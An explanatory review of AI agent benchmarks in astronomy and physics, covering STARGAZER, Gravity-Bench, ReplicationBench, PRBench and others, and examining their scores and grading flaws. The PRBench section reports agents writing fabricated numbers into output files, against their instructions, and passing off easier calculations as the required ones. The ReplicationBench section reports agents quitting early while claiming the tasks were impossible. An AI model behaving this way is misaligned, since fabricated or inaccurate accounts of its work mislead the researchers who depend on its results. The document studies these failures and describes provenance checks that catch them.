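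The same weakness appears in a search for dwarf galaxies, the faint companions of the Milky Way. In *Do Vision-Language Models See Dwarf Galaxies the Way We Do?*, Tanoglidis, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini diagnostic plots for 43,677 candidates that volunteers had already voted on. Where the volunteers largely agreed, the model found 89% of the candidates they considered real, and they had also considered 95% of the candidates it labelled real to be so. It also recognised 55 of 57 known dwarf galaxies.

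The model's confidence was much less useful. It labelled 12,599 candidates as dwarf galaxies but had high confidence in only 135 of them. Tanoglidis and colleagues then ran it ten times on each of 4,000 candidates, hoping that consistent answers would identify the best ones. But candidates with equally consistent answers had very different shares of the volunteers' votes. The volunteers can be wrong too, but an astronomer couldn't use the model's confidence or consistency to decide which candidates to observe with a telescope.

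Models may be better suited to ranking than to classification. In *Identifying Scientifically Interesting Galaxies with Vision-Language Models*, Cheng, Koblischke and Bovy (2026) had models score 20,000 Hubble images for scientific interest. The sample contained 167 unusual objects that an earlier search by machine learning and experts had found. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, put 98% of them in the top 2,000 or so, at a total cost of about $10. An astronomer would still have to look through those 2,000 images, a tenth of the original number. The test cannot measure how many unusual objects both the earlier search and the model missed.

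### Is sight still the bottleneck?

Newer models are much better at interpreting images, but tests on everyday pictures suggest that perception is still a weak point. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models in November on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting (23%). A model must also judge positions to read a value off a plotted spectrum or light curve.

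More reasoning did little to fix these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its score for consistently correct answers rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on vision questions. On AstroAlertBench, by contrast, reasoning added as many as 12 points, perhaps because much of the useful information there was numerical. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses.

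The 73% figure describes where errors occur and doesn't measure how common they are. The six weakest models produced about two thirds of all failures, and 58% of the questions include an image. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 98% of all questions correctly on a single attempt. Kelly and colleagues also used a much stricter measure, under which a model must answer each question in a group of four similar ones correctly four times. On vision questions, GPT-6.2 Astra met this standard for 90% of the groups, compared with 62% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 31% for the slightly older Claude Fable 5.1.

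Visual perception therefore still limits most models, but it limits the best one much less. It is unclear how far this progress carries over to astronomy, because the scores on AstroVLBench and AstroAlertBench come from older models, and a faint object a few pixels wide looks very different from an everyday object such as a coffee mug.

Better image perception would probably help models read the sharp radio maps and the plotted spectra. It would do little for the blurred radio maps if the detail is missing, and it would not help a model understand why an RR Lyrae star's light curve looks like noise. Models may not need plots of light curves and spectra, because both start as numbers. An astronomer can give the model the table or let an agent analyse it with code.

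## Can agents recover a planetary system from noisy measurements?

STARGAZER, the planet-finding benchmark from April 2026, gives an agent a table of a star's velocities and lets it analyse them with code. Liu and colleagues found that agents usually fitted the velocities well, but on harder tasks they often reported the wrong number of planets or the wrong orbits. None of the eight models passed any of the tasks on real stars, although several of those tasks have faulty reference answers.

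### Choosing when to observe

The earlier *Gravity-Bench-v1* (Koblischke, Jang and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the noise and tests how well agents plan their observations. It simulates pairs of stars that orbit each other. The agent can request both stars' exact positions at up to 100 moments, with at most ten per request, and then answers a question such as what one star's maximum speed is. Combining 50 questions with 16 simulated systems gives 206 tasks, a few of which add drag or change the law of gravity.

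The timing of observations matters because two stars on elongated orbits pass each other quickly. In one system, they spend only 0.2% of the time near their closest approach. An expert's program gets the closest distance wrong by 70% with 100 evenly spaced observations, but the error is only 2% with 50 well-planned ones.

Koblischke and colleagues allow larger errors, up to 70%, on tasks where evenly spaced observations do badly. Even so, o4-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model, solved only 49% of the tasks. Given the complete table of positions, it solved 74%, although every answer then had to be within 5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 22% without the complete table and 40% with it. The agents also stopped observing early. Of the 100 observations allowed, o4-mini-high used 33 on average and GPT-4o only 12.

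Two runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet show how planning can go wrong. In each, the agent had 40 observations to find a star's top speed, which it calculated from the distance between successive positions. In one run, the agent recorded when the star was fastest, observed more closely around those times and gave an answer that was 2% off.

In the other run, the agent lost track of the observation times. Spacing observations more closely raises the calculated speed even if the star isn't moving any faster, because a straight line between two distant points is shorter than the curved path the star follows. The agent apparently mistook this gain in accuracy for a real increase in speed. It kept observing a slow part of the orbit, and its answer was 45% off.

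Gravity-Bench gives agents exact positions, so it cannot test whether they can separate a signal from noise. A later benchmark, *MaD Physics* (2026), covers three areas of physics and requires agents to weigh the quality of each observation against its cost.

### How STARGAZER works

STARGAZER adds noise but fixes the observation times in advance. For each measurement, the agent receives the time, the velocity, an error bar and a label for the instrument. It also receives the star's mass. The velocity at time t is

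v(t) = v₁(t) + v₂(t) + … + γ + ε(t),

with one term for each planet. The constant γ is the star's steady motion towards or away from us, and ε(t) is the noise from the instrument and the star. If several instruments took the measurements, each has its own γ.

A planet on a fixed elliptical orbit contributes

vᵢ(t) = K [cos(θ(t) + ω) + e cos ω].

Here K is the amplitude (half the full velocity swing), e is the eccentricity, and ω describes how the ellipse is turned. The angle θ(t) is the planet's position along its orbit, measured from its closest point to the star. It depends on the period P, the eccentricity and where the planet started. A circular orbit gives a sine wave, but on an elongated orbit the planet speeds up near the star, so the curve has a sharper peak.

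Liu and colleagues generated 100 tasks from this equation. Each simulated star has one to four planets, with periods of 2 to 300 days and masses up to Jupiter's. The agent gets 30 to 100 measurements with error bars of roughly 0.5 to 5 metres per second. About 40% of the stars also have noise that varies as the star rotates, which makes neighbouring errors correlated. The 20 easy, 40 medium and 40 hard tasks differ in features such as the number of planets and the strength of their signals. Another 20 tasks use archival measurements of real stars.

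The agent runs Python code, submits a proposed set of planets and learns which of four criteria it has met. It can revise and resubmit, and only the best submission counts. On easy tasks it has 200,000 tokens, 10 minutes and three submissions. These limits rise to 900,000 tokens, 25 minutes and ten submissions on hard tasks. Liu and colleagues set them at about three times what successful trial runs typically needed.

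An astronomer never gets this kind of feedback. An agent that learns that two planets is the wrong number can simply try three.

### Four conditions for a pass

The first criterion limits the residuals, the differences between the measured velocities yᵢ and the proposed ones ŷᵢ. Their root-mean-square size must satisfy

RMS = √[ (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² ] ≤ 1.5 σ̃,

where N is the number of measurements and σ̃ the median error bar.

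The next criterion uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard way of deciding whether a better fit justifies a more complicated model:

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln N.

L is the likelihood of the data at the best fit, and k is the number of free parameters (here, five per planet and one per instrument). A lower BIC is better. Extra planets always improve the fit, even if they only follow the noise, so the term k ln N penalises them.

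Suppose an agent has 75 measurements from one instrument and is considering adding a second planet to its model. The second planet would raise the number of parameters from 6 to 11 and the penalty by 5 ln 75, or about 21.6. It is worth adding only if it raises twice the log-likelihood, 2 ln L, by more than that amount. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the sum of (residual/error bar)² must fall by more than 21.6.

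An agent can make this comparison to choose the number of planets, but STARGAZER's grader does not. It only requires the answer to have a lower BIC than a flat line, which represents a star without planets. An answer with one planet usually passes this test even if the star has two.

The third criterion compares the orbits. The grader pairs each submitted planet j with a true planet i so as to make the distances between them as small as possible. The distance is

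dᵢⱼ = 4 RMS(vᵢ − vⱼ)/Kᵢ + |ln(Pⱼ/Pᵢ)| + ½ |ln(Kⱼ/Kᵢ)| + ½ |eⱼ − eᵢ|.

The first term compares the two planets' velocity curves and has the most weight. The grader rejects pairs with a distance above 5 and calculates the match score from the rest:

S = (average of e^(−d)) − 0.25 × |true number of planets − submitted number|.

The match score must be at least 0.8. For example, an answer for a single planet on a circular orbit fails if the amplitude is 10% too large, even if everything else is correct. The difference between the curves is a sine wave with an RMS of 0.07K, so the distance is 0.28 + 0.05 = 0.33 and the match score is e^(−0.33), or 0.72. An amplitude error of up to about 7% would pass.

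Finally, the number of planets must be right. Liu and colleagues' formula also deducts from the match score for a wrong number. One planet too many or too few limits the score to 0.75, so a submission with the wrong number can never reach 0.8. The deduction appears in their results too, because one failed run scored −0.008, which would be impossible without it. This contradicts their description of the two criteria as separate, with a submission able to pass either one while failing the other.

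An agent that reports the wrong number of planets therefore fails two of the four criteria. Liu and colleagues average the pass rates on these two to measure physical recovery, meaning whether the agent found the right planets and orbits, so missing one faint planet counts as a failure in both rates.

### One success and one failure

In a medium task, GPT-5.2 had to find two planets from 75 measurements over 107 days. The planets' periods were 31.2 and 117.6 days, so the measurements covered less than one orbit of the outer planet. The agent began with a periodogram, a chart of how well a wave of each possible period fits the data. The strongest peak was near 105 days.

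GPT-5.2 then fitted one planet, and the fitted period reached 300 days, the longest the agent had allowed. The residuals were still 9.16 metres per second, almost nine times the error bars. The agent took this as a sign that something was missing and made a periodogram of the residuals, which had a strong peak at 31 days.

Fitting both planets together gave periods of 31.1 and 116.6 days and reduced the residuals to 1.13 metres per second. The sum of (residual/error bar)² fell from roughly 5,600 to 86, far exceeding the required improvement of 21.6. The first submission passed with a match score of 0.93, after 11 steps and 68,000 tokens.

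GPT-5-mini failed on a hard task with three planets and only 43 measurements. The planets had periods of 76, 112 and 167 days, each about one and a half times the last. The agent found only two planets, with periods of 111.7 and 164.5 days. Its fit left residuals of 1.08 metres per second, compared with error bars of 0.93, and easily met both statistical criteria.

The agent reported angles incorrectly in its first two submissions. After it corrected them, it failed only on the match score and the number of planets. It submitted the same answer four times, made small changes and tried a single planet, but never tried three. It ran out of attempts after ten submissions and 730,000 tokens.

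Both periods are within 2% of true ones, so the agent had apparently found two of the three planets. Liu and colleagues instead call the periods aliases, which are false periods that appear in a periodogram because of the timing of the measurements or other signals. The agent's match score was low partly because it lost points for the missing planet. The rest of the shortfall must come mainly from the two velocity curves, which the third planet's signal had probably distorted.

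The measurements probably supported a third planet. Adding one would raise the BIC penalty by 5 ln 43, or 18.8, but should lower the sum of (residual/error bar)² by about 31. The two-planet fit leaves a sum of about 58, while a correct fit with 16 free parameters should leave about 43 − 16 = 27. The evidence is much weaker than in GPT-5.2's task, but the feedback had already ruled out both one planet and two.

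### Results on simulated stars

The table shows the average pass rates over three runs. The first two rows are ordinary programs that don't use a language model.

| Program or model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Real stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical software | 95.0% | 35.0% | 5.0% | not reported |
| Nested sampling | 95.0% | 32.5% | 0% | not reported |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 80.0% | 30.8% | 4.2% | 0% |
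| GPT-5-mini | 76.7% | 33.6% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7% | 35.0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.3% | 22.5% | 0.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 5.8% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 40.0% | 24.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus | 26.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13.3% | 17.9% | 0.8% | 0% |

The classical software searches a periodogram, fits an orbit and adds another planet if this lowers the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) by more than 10. Nested sampling is a Bayesian method for comparing models with different numbers of planets. Both methods found only about 1.1 planets per star on average, so they succeeded mainly when there was one planet to find. The best agents did no better than these methods on medium tasks and did worse on easy ones.

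Some failures on easy tasks came from unreliability. For example, o3-mini passed only 40% of single attempts but solved 95% of the easy tasks at least once in three runs.

On hard tasks, the agents fit the data much better than they recovered the planets. Of the answers Claude Sonnet 4.6 submitted, 97% met the limit on residuals, but only 10% had the right number of planets and 3% a sufficient match score. GPT-5.2 got the number right 60% of the time, but often without finding the planets' orbits, since only 12% of its answers had a sufficient match score.

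These figures are approximate because the reported results don't fully agree. In one table, GPT-5-mini passes 2.5% of the hard tasks, but in another, none of its answers to hard tasks has a high enough match score to pass, so the two tables can't both be correct for the same submissions.

Most runs on hard tasks also ended because the agent ran out of tokens, time or tool calls. Seven of the eight models finished fewer than 6% of these tasks within the limits. Liu and colleagues argue that more computation would help little and point out that the failed run used almost eleven times as many tokens as the successful one. But the two runs used different models on different tasks. To test the claim, they would have to give the same agents larger budgets on the same tasks.

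The eight models all date from April 2026 or earlier. In June, the benchmark's website still listed only these eight, with no scores for later models such as GPT-6 Astra.

### How much do written instructions help?

Four of the models also tried the tasks with five short guides in their instructions. Liu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, which was not one of the eight models, write the guides by summarising successful runs on easy tasks. The guides explain how to recognise aliases, fit elongated orbits, calculate a planet's starting position, search the residuals for more planets and submit before time runs out.

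| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-codex | 80.0% → 74.6% | 30.8% → 53.2% | 4.2% → 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7% → 100% | 35.0% → 56.7% | 5.0% → 16.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.7% → 90.0% | 33.6% → 35.8% | 2.5% → 2.5% |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus | 26.7% → 48.3% | 25.0% → 23.3% | 1.6% → 0% |

With the guides, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on hard tasks more than tripled and GPT-5.3-codex's rose sixfold, and both models clearly beat the classical software on medium and hard tasks. Liu and colleagues conclude that the guides do not reliably carry over to hard tasks, but this is true only of the two weaker models.

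Liu and colleagues also attribute the gains almost entirely to efficiency, because more runs finished within the budget. Efficiency did matter, since GPT-5.3-codex finished 48% of the hard tasks with the guides and 7.5% without them.

However, the submitted answers also improved. On medium tasks, the share of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers with a sufficient match score rose from 39% to 82%, and the share with the right number of planets rose from 77% to 95%. The share that met the limit on residuals fell slightly. The guides must have done more than save time, since the share of correct orbits doubled. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues say that the guides helped the stronger models get closer to the correct orbits.

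So the strong models' low scores reflected missing know-how as well as weak reasoning. Some of that know-how was specific to the benchmark, such as how it defines a planet's starting position, and an astronomer new to the benchmark would need to learn it too.

The guides also contain questionable advice. One recommends against adding another planet when the residuals are less than twice the noise. In GPT-5-mini's failed task, the residuals were only 1.16 times the error bars even though a planet was still missing, so following this rule would have ended the search too early.

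### Why did every agent fail on real stars?

Eight models made three attempts at each of the tasks for the 20 real stars, and all 480 attempts failed. Of the submitted answers, all had a better BIC than a flat line, 40% met the limit on residuals, and 27% had the right number of planets, but none met the required match score.

Liu and colleagues say that human experts solved these tasks "under the same condition". To check the reference answers, Liu's team refitted each star's velocities with RadVel, a standard program, and recovered the published values. But they do not report whether the published solutions pass STARGAZER's grader, and for some stars those solutions could not pass.

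HD 189733 is an active star with one giant planet. Boisse, Moutou and colleagues fitted the planet's orbit to the same 33 velocities that STARGAZER uses in *Stellar activity of planetary host star HD 189733* (2008). Their average error bar was 3.5 metres per second, so the limit on residuals would be about 5.3. The published orbit leaves residuals of 9.1 because dark spots on the rotating star also shift the velocities. An agent could reduce the residuals by adding planets to its model, but its planet count would then be wrong.

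Boisse and colleagues also had information that the agents lack. They took the planet's period from its passages in front of the star and used the shapes of the spectral lines to correct for the spots.

The same problem could affect some simulated stars. The error bars on their measurements can be as small as 0.5 metres per second, while the noise from the star can reach 1.6. In the worst case, even a model with the correct planets would leave residuals of about 1.7, more than twice the limit of 0.75. Liu and colleagues say they removed unsolvable tasks, but they don't explain how they identified them.

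The reference answers also have the wrong number of planets for GJ 581 and HD 37124. STARGAZER counts four planets around GJ 581, but astronomers now accept three. It counts two around HD 37124 and cites a 2005 paper, but *A Survey of Multiple Planet Systems* (2009) says that paper reported a third. *Detecting extrasolar planets from stellar radial velocities using Bayesian evidence* (2010) reanalyzed the same 52 measurements and also found three.

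The benchmark also lists two planets for HD 215152, but the paper that Liu and colleagues cite for it reports four. Delisle, Ségransan and colleagues (2018), in *The HARPS search for southern extra-solar planets*, found all four in the same 373 measurements, so an agent that reproduced their result would fail. A 2011 analysis had found two planets, using only 171 measurements.

Even an agent looking for the right number of planets would find this star difficult. The strongest signal in its velocities has a period of about 3,000 days and comes from the star's magnetic cycle. Delisle and colleagues removed it using a measure of magnetic activity from calcium lines, but the agents don't receive that measure. The amplitudes also depend on how many planets the model includes. When they fitted four planets instead of one, the first planet's amplitude fell from 1.07 to 0.96 metres per second. That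 10% change is larger than the match score allows for an otherwise perfect orbit.

The benchmark also uses HD 10180 in two tasks with the same 190 measurements, but one reference answer has five planets and the other has seven. An agent that gives the same answer in both tasks must fail at least one of them.

Together, these problems affect at least five of the 20 tasks. They can't explain failures on stars such as HD 179949, which has one known planet and whose velocity varies by 113 metres per second in each direction. Planets like this are usually easy to find, so a score of zero is suspicious.

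One possible explanation is a mistake in the reference orbits. The match score depends on where the planet is at the first measurement, so Liu and colleagues had to convert the published timings to their own starting point. An error in that conversion would make even a perfect analysis fail. They also compared the agents' periods and amplitudes directly with the published values, which avoids this problem, and still found no complete match. But that comparison required agreement within the published uncertainties. For HD 189733, the published period is uncertain by less than a fifth of a second, and 33 velocity measurements can't determine it nearly that precisely.

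Some agents did make large errors. For HD 88133, Gemini 3.1 Pro found the right period but gave an amplitude of 77.6 metres per second instead of 36.1. For HD 69830, it is less clear that the agents were at fault. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all found the correct periods of its three planets, then overestimated the amplitudes in nearly the same way. GPT-5.2, for example, gave 8.3, 7.2 and 2.9 metres per second instead of 3.5, 2.7 and 2.2. Three models are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. They may have found the same misleading fit, or the task's data may be faulty.

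Liu and colleagues could largely settle the matter by submitting the published orbits to the grader and running the classical software on the real stars. Until they do, a score of zero is poor evidence of how far agents are behind astronomers. It is also poor evidence against contamination, although Liu and colleagues use it that way, because a model that remembered the published orbits might also have failed.

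### How well do astronomers do?

The blind challenge that Dumusque and colleagues organised gives a better idea of human performance, since most of its planets were simulated. From October 2014 to June 2015, eight teams searched for planets in up to 14 systems, some simulated and some based on real measurements. Dumusque generated the data. To make the simulated noise realistic, he modelled its short-term part on six nights of observations of the star Tau Ceti and added the effects of starspots and magnetic cycles.

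A planet is easier to find if its signal is large compared with the scatter and if there are many measurements. Dumusque and colleagues combined these factors in one ratio:

(amplitude of the planet's signal / scatter of the velocities) × √(number of measurements).

With 500 measurements and a scatter of 3 metres per second, a planet with an amplitude of 1 metre per second has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 7.5, which was roughly the lowest ratio for reliable detection. With 75 measurements and the same scatter, the amplitude would have to be 2.6 metres per second to reach that ratio.

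The most successful team detected 15 of the 18 planets above this limit and was confident enough to publish 11. Of the 30 weaker planets, it detected six and would have published four. The other four teams that analysed every system detected between seven and 12 of the stronger planets. One team announced nine false planets with ratios above 7.5, and another announced six, five of which were signals caused by the star's rotation.

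The methods made a large difference. The best teams compared models with different numbers of planets and allowed for noise in which neighbouring errors are related. None of STARGAZER's five guides mentions this kind of noise.

The astronomers had much more time and data than STARGAZER's agents. They worked for eight months, usually with more than 400 measurements per star, and received indicators of stellar activity. An agent has at most 25 minutes on a simulated star, 100 measurements and no activity indicators, but it learns whether its answer is right and can try again.

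The scoring also differs, because Dumusque and colleagues counted individual planets, whereas STARGAZER requires the whole system to be correct. By that rule, even the best team would have failed many of the systems. For example, nobody found two planets with periods of about nine years, because the measurements covered only four years. Two teams detected a planet with a six-year period but reported about half its true period. Dumusque and colleagues advise astronomers to wait until the measurements cover a complete orbit before working out a planet's properties.

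STARGAZER's measurements span only two to four times the shortest orbital period, so an outer planet may not complete an orbit in that time. GPT-5.2 succeeded in such a case because the planet's signal was about 30 times the error bars. With a weaker signal, a careful astronomer might report a possible planet and ask for more observations. The human teams could mark a signal as detected but not ready for publication. An agent in STARGAZER has to include the planet or leave it out, and it fails the whole task if it chooses wrong.

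## Can agents reproduce published results from the original data?

Reproducing a paper covers more of an astronomer's work than finding planets in a table of velocities. Agents from 2025 completed about a fifth of these tasks in astrophysics. Newer agents do better but still complete only a minority, and many of their wrong results look normal.

### Twenty astrophysics papers

ReplicationBench covers 20 astrophysics papers, on subjects from clouds on Mars to the expansion of the universe. Its makers divided the papers into 111 tasks, most of which they wrote with the papers' authors. Christine Ye, who led the project mostly between March and May 2025, says in *candid thoughts on ReplicationBench* (2025) that one aim was to give everyone involved a realistic idea of what agents do well and badly in real research.

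In each task, the agent must reproduce one of the paper's results, usually a number or a short list of numbers. It receives the data and the text of the paper with the relevant values blanked out, and has six hours to write and run code. A program then checks whether the answer is within a tolerance the paper's author chose. About a third of the tasks require simple measurements or statistics, and another third require fitting a physical or statistical model.

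One of the easy tasks is to count the stars in the Gaia space telescope's catalogue that meet four criteria. The answer is 864,268. This takes only a few lines of code, but every criterion has to be right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at a similar selection for a paper on the motions of Gaia's stars. It found no stars and flagged a possible mix-up of units. Gaia measures parallax, the tiny yearly shift in a star's position, and a star with a parallax of 0.002 arcseconds is 500 parsecs, or 0.5 kiloparsecs, away. A program that treats the 500 as kiloparsecs puts the star far outside the galaxy, where it fails any test for nearby stars. After several attempts to fix the problem, the agent used a simpler selection that was wrong.

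The hardest tasks come from a paper on Abacus, a program that simulates how gravity gathers matter into galaxies. Such programs usually simulate one box of particles and treat the rest of the universe as endless copies of it, so each particle is pulled by infinitely many others. Abacus adds up the nearby forces directly and approximates the distant ones. The agent has to measure the accuracy of these forces by comparing them with results from the Ewald method, which is slow but nearly exact. It needs a working force calculation of its own before it can make the comparison. Experts gave the Abacus tasks an average difficulty of 8.8, compared with 2.2 for the easiest papers.

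The table shows the results for seven models. Each tried every task six times.

| Model | Average score | Weighted by difficulty | Best of six attempts | Median running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 19% | 39% | 40 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19% | 17% | 36% | 31 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19% | 17% | 33% | 37 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 15% | 28% | 18 minutes |
| OpenAI o3 | 16% | 13% | 31% | 5 minutes |
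| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 12% | 33% | 18 minutes |
| o4-mini | 14% | 12% | 22% | 2 minutes |

The benchmark's summary also gives the best score as "under 20%". That was probably true before Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the table, was added. Each score has a statistical error of two to three points, so the order of the first four models means little.

All the models scored lower when harder tasks counted for more. They were also unreliable. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored almost twice as high on its best attempts as on average.

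These scores are now old, and newer models would probably do much better. Anyone can run a new model on Harbor's *replicationbench*, a version with 90 of the tasks, but no scores for 2026 models seem to have been published.

### What the papers' authors found

Astronomers who read the agents' logs found three main kinds of failure. Some agents gave up after using only a small part of their six hours, claiming that the task was impossible or needed too much computing power. This was most common with o3 and o4-mini, which typically stopped after five and two minutes respectively.

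Other agents had the right plan but couldn't carry it out, a failure that is at least easy to see. In one task with large simulation files, Gemini 2.5 Pro's program was too slow, and in another, Claude Sonnet 4 got stuck sending the same empty command more than ten times.

Mistakes in the analysis itself are much harder to spot. One paper measures gas that black holes blow out of galaxies. Each hydrogen line in the spectrum is the sum of a narrow peak, from gas that stays in the galaxy, and a broad one, from the outflow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet separated the two peaks fairly well in the first task. In the second, it wrote new code that fitted only one peak to each line, and recorded that there was no broad peak. Anyone reading the output would think the agent had looked for an outflow and not found one.

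The agent later needed to correct the outflow's brightness for dust, which dims the hydrogen line Hβ more than Hα. It used the formula

E = 2.33 log₁₀[(Hα/Hβ)/2.85],

where E measures the reddening by dust and Hα/Hβ is the ratio of the two lines' strengths. Suppose the ratio is 6 in the outflow but 4 in the single fitted peak. The correct reddening is then 0.75, and the agent would get 0.34. It combined this correction from one kind of gas with the brightness and speed of the other, so its final figure for the outflow didn't describe either.

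In another case, it is less obvious that the agent was wrong. A paper on calibrating a radio telescope compares simple and complicated statistical models by calculating the evidence for each with a formula. OpenAI's o3 used a different formula, essentially the Bayesian information criterion from the planet searches. As the models became more complicated, the evidence rose steeply and then fell slowly, as it should, but it peaked in the wrong place. The paper's author thought that o3 had reproduced the "spirit" of the task, but o3 hadn't used the correct formula, which was in the paper.

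Ten of the authors also rated three of the models on understanding their tasks and on carrying them out. All three scored higher on understanding. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, scored 4.3 out of 5 for understanding and 3.4 for execution.

Some correct answers may not have come from analysis. When told to guess without running code, o3 still got 8% of the answers right, half its normal score, while GPT-5 got only about 2%. With the published values left in the text, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 19% to 46%, largely because it copied numbers it was supposed to calculate. GPT-5 and the two newer Claude models gained nothing. Blanking out the values is therefore essential, at least for some models.

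Agents do much better when they are given a paper's original code and only have to get it running. CORE-Bench tests this skill on papers from several sciences. According to Princeton's *CORE-Bench Hard* results page, Claude Opus 4.5 did so well in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, that the benchmark's makers declared the benchmark solved. The model had done far worse in the makers' own agent software. ReplicationBench also used simple agent software, so its scores may underestimate what even 2025 models can do.

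### Code for astronomical plots

*ASTROVISBENCH* (Joseph, Husain and colleagues, 2025) tests models on smaller pieces of astronomers' work. It draws on 110 tutorial notebooks (documents that combine code, explanations and plots) that two American observatory organisations publish for researchers. GPT-4o divided the notebooks into 432 data-processing tasks and 432 plotting tasks and wrote a request for each, worded as an astronomer might ask an assistant.

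In a processing task, the model might have to select stars from a catalogue or align two images. The grader runs the model's code and the original code, then compares the variables that the later plot depends on. If the plot needs three variables and the model gets two right, it scores 2/3. The model can use any method that produces the same values, but a scientifically correct answer could still fail if it uses different units or a different data format.

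Plots are harder to grade because a good plot can differ from the original in its colours, symbols or axes. A vision-language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compares the two plots and their code. It grades the new plot as having no error if it conveys the same key information, a minor error if it needs small adjustments, and a major error if it conveys something very different.

To check Claude's grading, Joseph and colleagues had five professional astronomers grade the plots from 30 tasks. The astronomers agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs. Claude's grades had a correlation of 0.82 with the astronomers' average. Claude could get this higher correlation without being a better judge than an astronomer, because an average of five opinions is less erratic than a single one. Joseph and colleagues also picked Claude because it did best of five models on these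 same 30 tasks, which makes the 0.82 slightly too high.

Even the best models of early 2025 had difficulty with both kinds of task. They often lacked knowledge of specialised astronomy software libraries, and their plots didn't meet the field's standards.

AstroVisBench is easier than reproducing a paper because its plotting tasks start from the notebook's own processing code, so a model's processing mistakes can't affect the plot. The notebooks are also public, and models may have seen them in training.

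### Physics papers from scratch

Many physics papers start from equations rather than measurements. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), from the same Peking University physics school as PHYBench, uses 30 papers whose main results come from simulations or other heavy computation. The papers cover fields from nuclear physics to quantum optics. Experts first reproduced each paper to confirm that it was possible and to obtain reference data.

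The agent gets the paper and a list of the data it must produce, but no code. A second agent grades the work using the experts' code, data and scoring rules. The overall score is

0.05 × method + 0.30 × code + 0.60 × data + 0.05 × completeness.

The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34% overall. This combines scores of 78% for understanding the method, 43% for its code, 21% for its data and 92% for handing in everything required. The same model scored 28.5% with different agent software, OpenCode. The four other models scored between 18% and 21%. No agent scored above 90% in all four categories on any paper.

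Like the astronomers' ratings, these scores show that agents are much better at understanding a paper than at reproducing it. The best agent earned a quarter of its 34 points for describing the method and submitting all the files.

Small mistakes often ruined otherwise sound calculations. In a task on electrons escaping from atoms in strong laser light, the agent described the equations correctly but reversed a condition in its code, which excluded the main ways for an electron to escape. In a task on very short light pulses, the agent left out a step that puts data in the right order. This moved the pulse by 500 femtoseconds, out of the time range the agent had to report, so the results showed almost no light. Neither mistake stopped the program or produced an error message.

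Agents also replaced the required calculation with an easier one. The particles in an atomic nucleus create the forces that hold them together, so a proper calculation has to adjust the particles and forces until they are consistent. In one task, the agent used fixed forces instead. It got the total binding energy and the size of the nucleus roughly right, but the energies of individual particles were off by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, against a tolerance of 0.5 million. The simplified calculation would have passed a check of only the total energy and the size.

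The most serious problem was fabricated data. When a simulation crashed or ran too slowly, some agents wrote made-up numbers into the output files, although their instructions forbade this. One agent wrote much of the code for a simulation of interacting quantum particles, but then drew the figures from simple decay curves whose parameters it had typed in. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, describes agents in other fields that also complete an easier task and report it as the real one, or report numbers that no run produced. The output files alone often don't reveal this, so graders need to inspect the agent's code and log to confirm that the numbers came from a real computation (a provenance check).

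UniPat AI (2026), in *PAPERBENCHX*, built this check into the grading. After the agent finishes, the grader deletes all the agent's results, reruns its code and scores only the new output. The benchmark has 93 papers, mainly from antenna design, optics, chemistry and materials science, and none from astronomy. Agents have to use each field's specialised simulation software, and the time limits range from 4 to 72 hours.

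The tests took place in autumn 2026 and included much newer models than PRBench did. GPT-6 Astra did best, earning 59% of the available points on average, but it passed the 90% mark that counts as a full reproduction on only 13 of the 93 papers (14%). Seventy-one of the papers were not fully reproduced by any of the ten agents.

No agent fully reproduced any paper in PRBench, so this looks like progress, but the scores don't show how much of it comes from better models. PRBench is stricter, requiring 90% in each of four categories, while *PAPERBENCHX* requires only 90% overall. The two benchmarks also use different papers and software.

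### A Hubble constant from nowhere

An agent can do every calculation correctly and still report a measurement that its data cannot provide, an error that is harder for another physicist to find than a wrong sign in a program. Rawat and Flek (2026) found an example in *Plausible but Wrong*, where they tested CMBAgent, an open-source system of cooperating agents for cosmology and astrophysics, on 18 tasks.

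Fourteen of the tasks require CAMB, a standard program that calculates how the afterglow of the Big Bang should look in a universe with given properties. Each run's score, from 0 to 1, is the accuracy of the settings multiplied by the accuracy of the resulting curve. CMBAgent averaged 0.85 with access to CAMB's documentation and 0.15 without it. GPT-4o-mini without the agent software scored close to zero.

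Without the documentation, nearly half of CMBAgent's runs used mostly correct settings but still produced a wrong curve. Even with it, the agent failed two of the tasks almost completely. In one, it usually left out an option that controls the units, so the curve was wrong by a factor of about 100,000, and it reported the result without comment.

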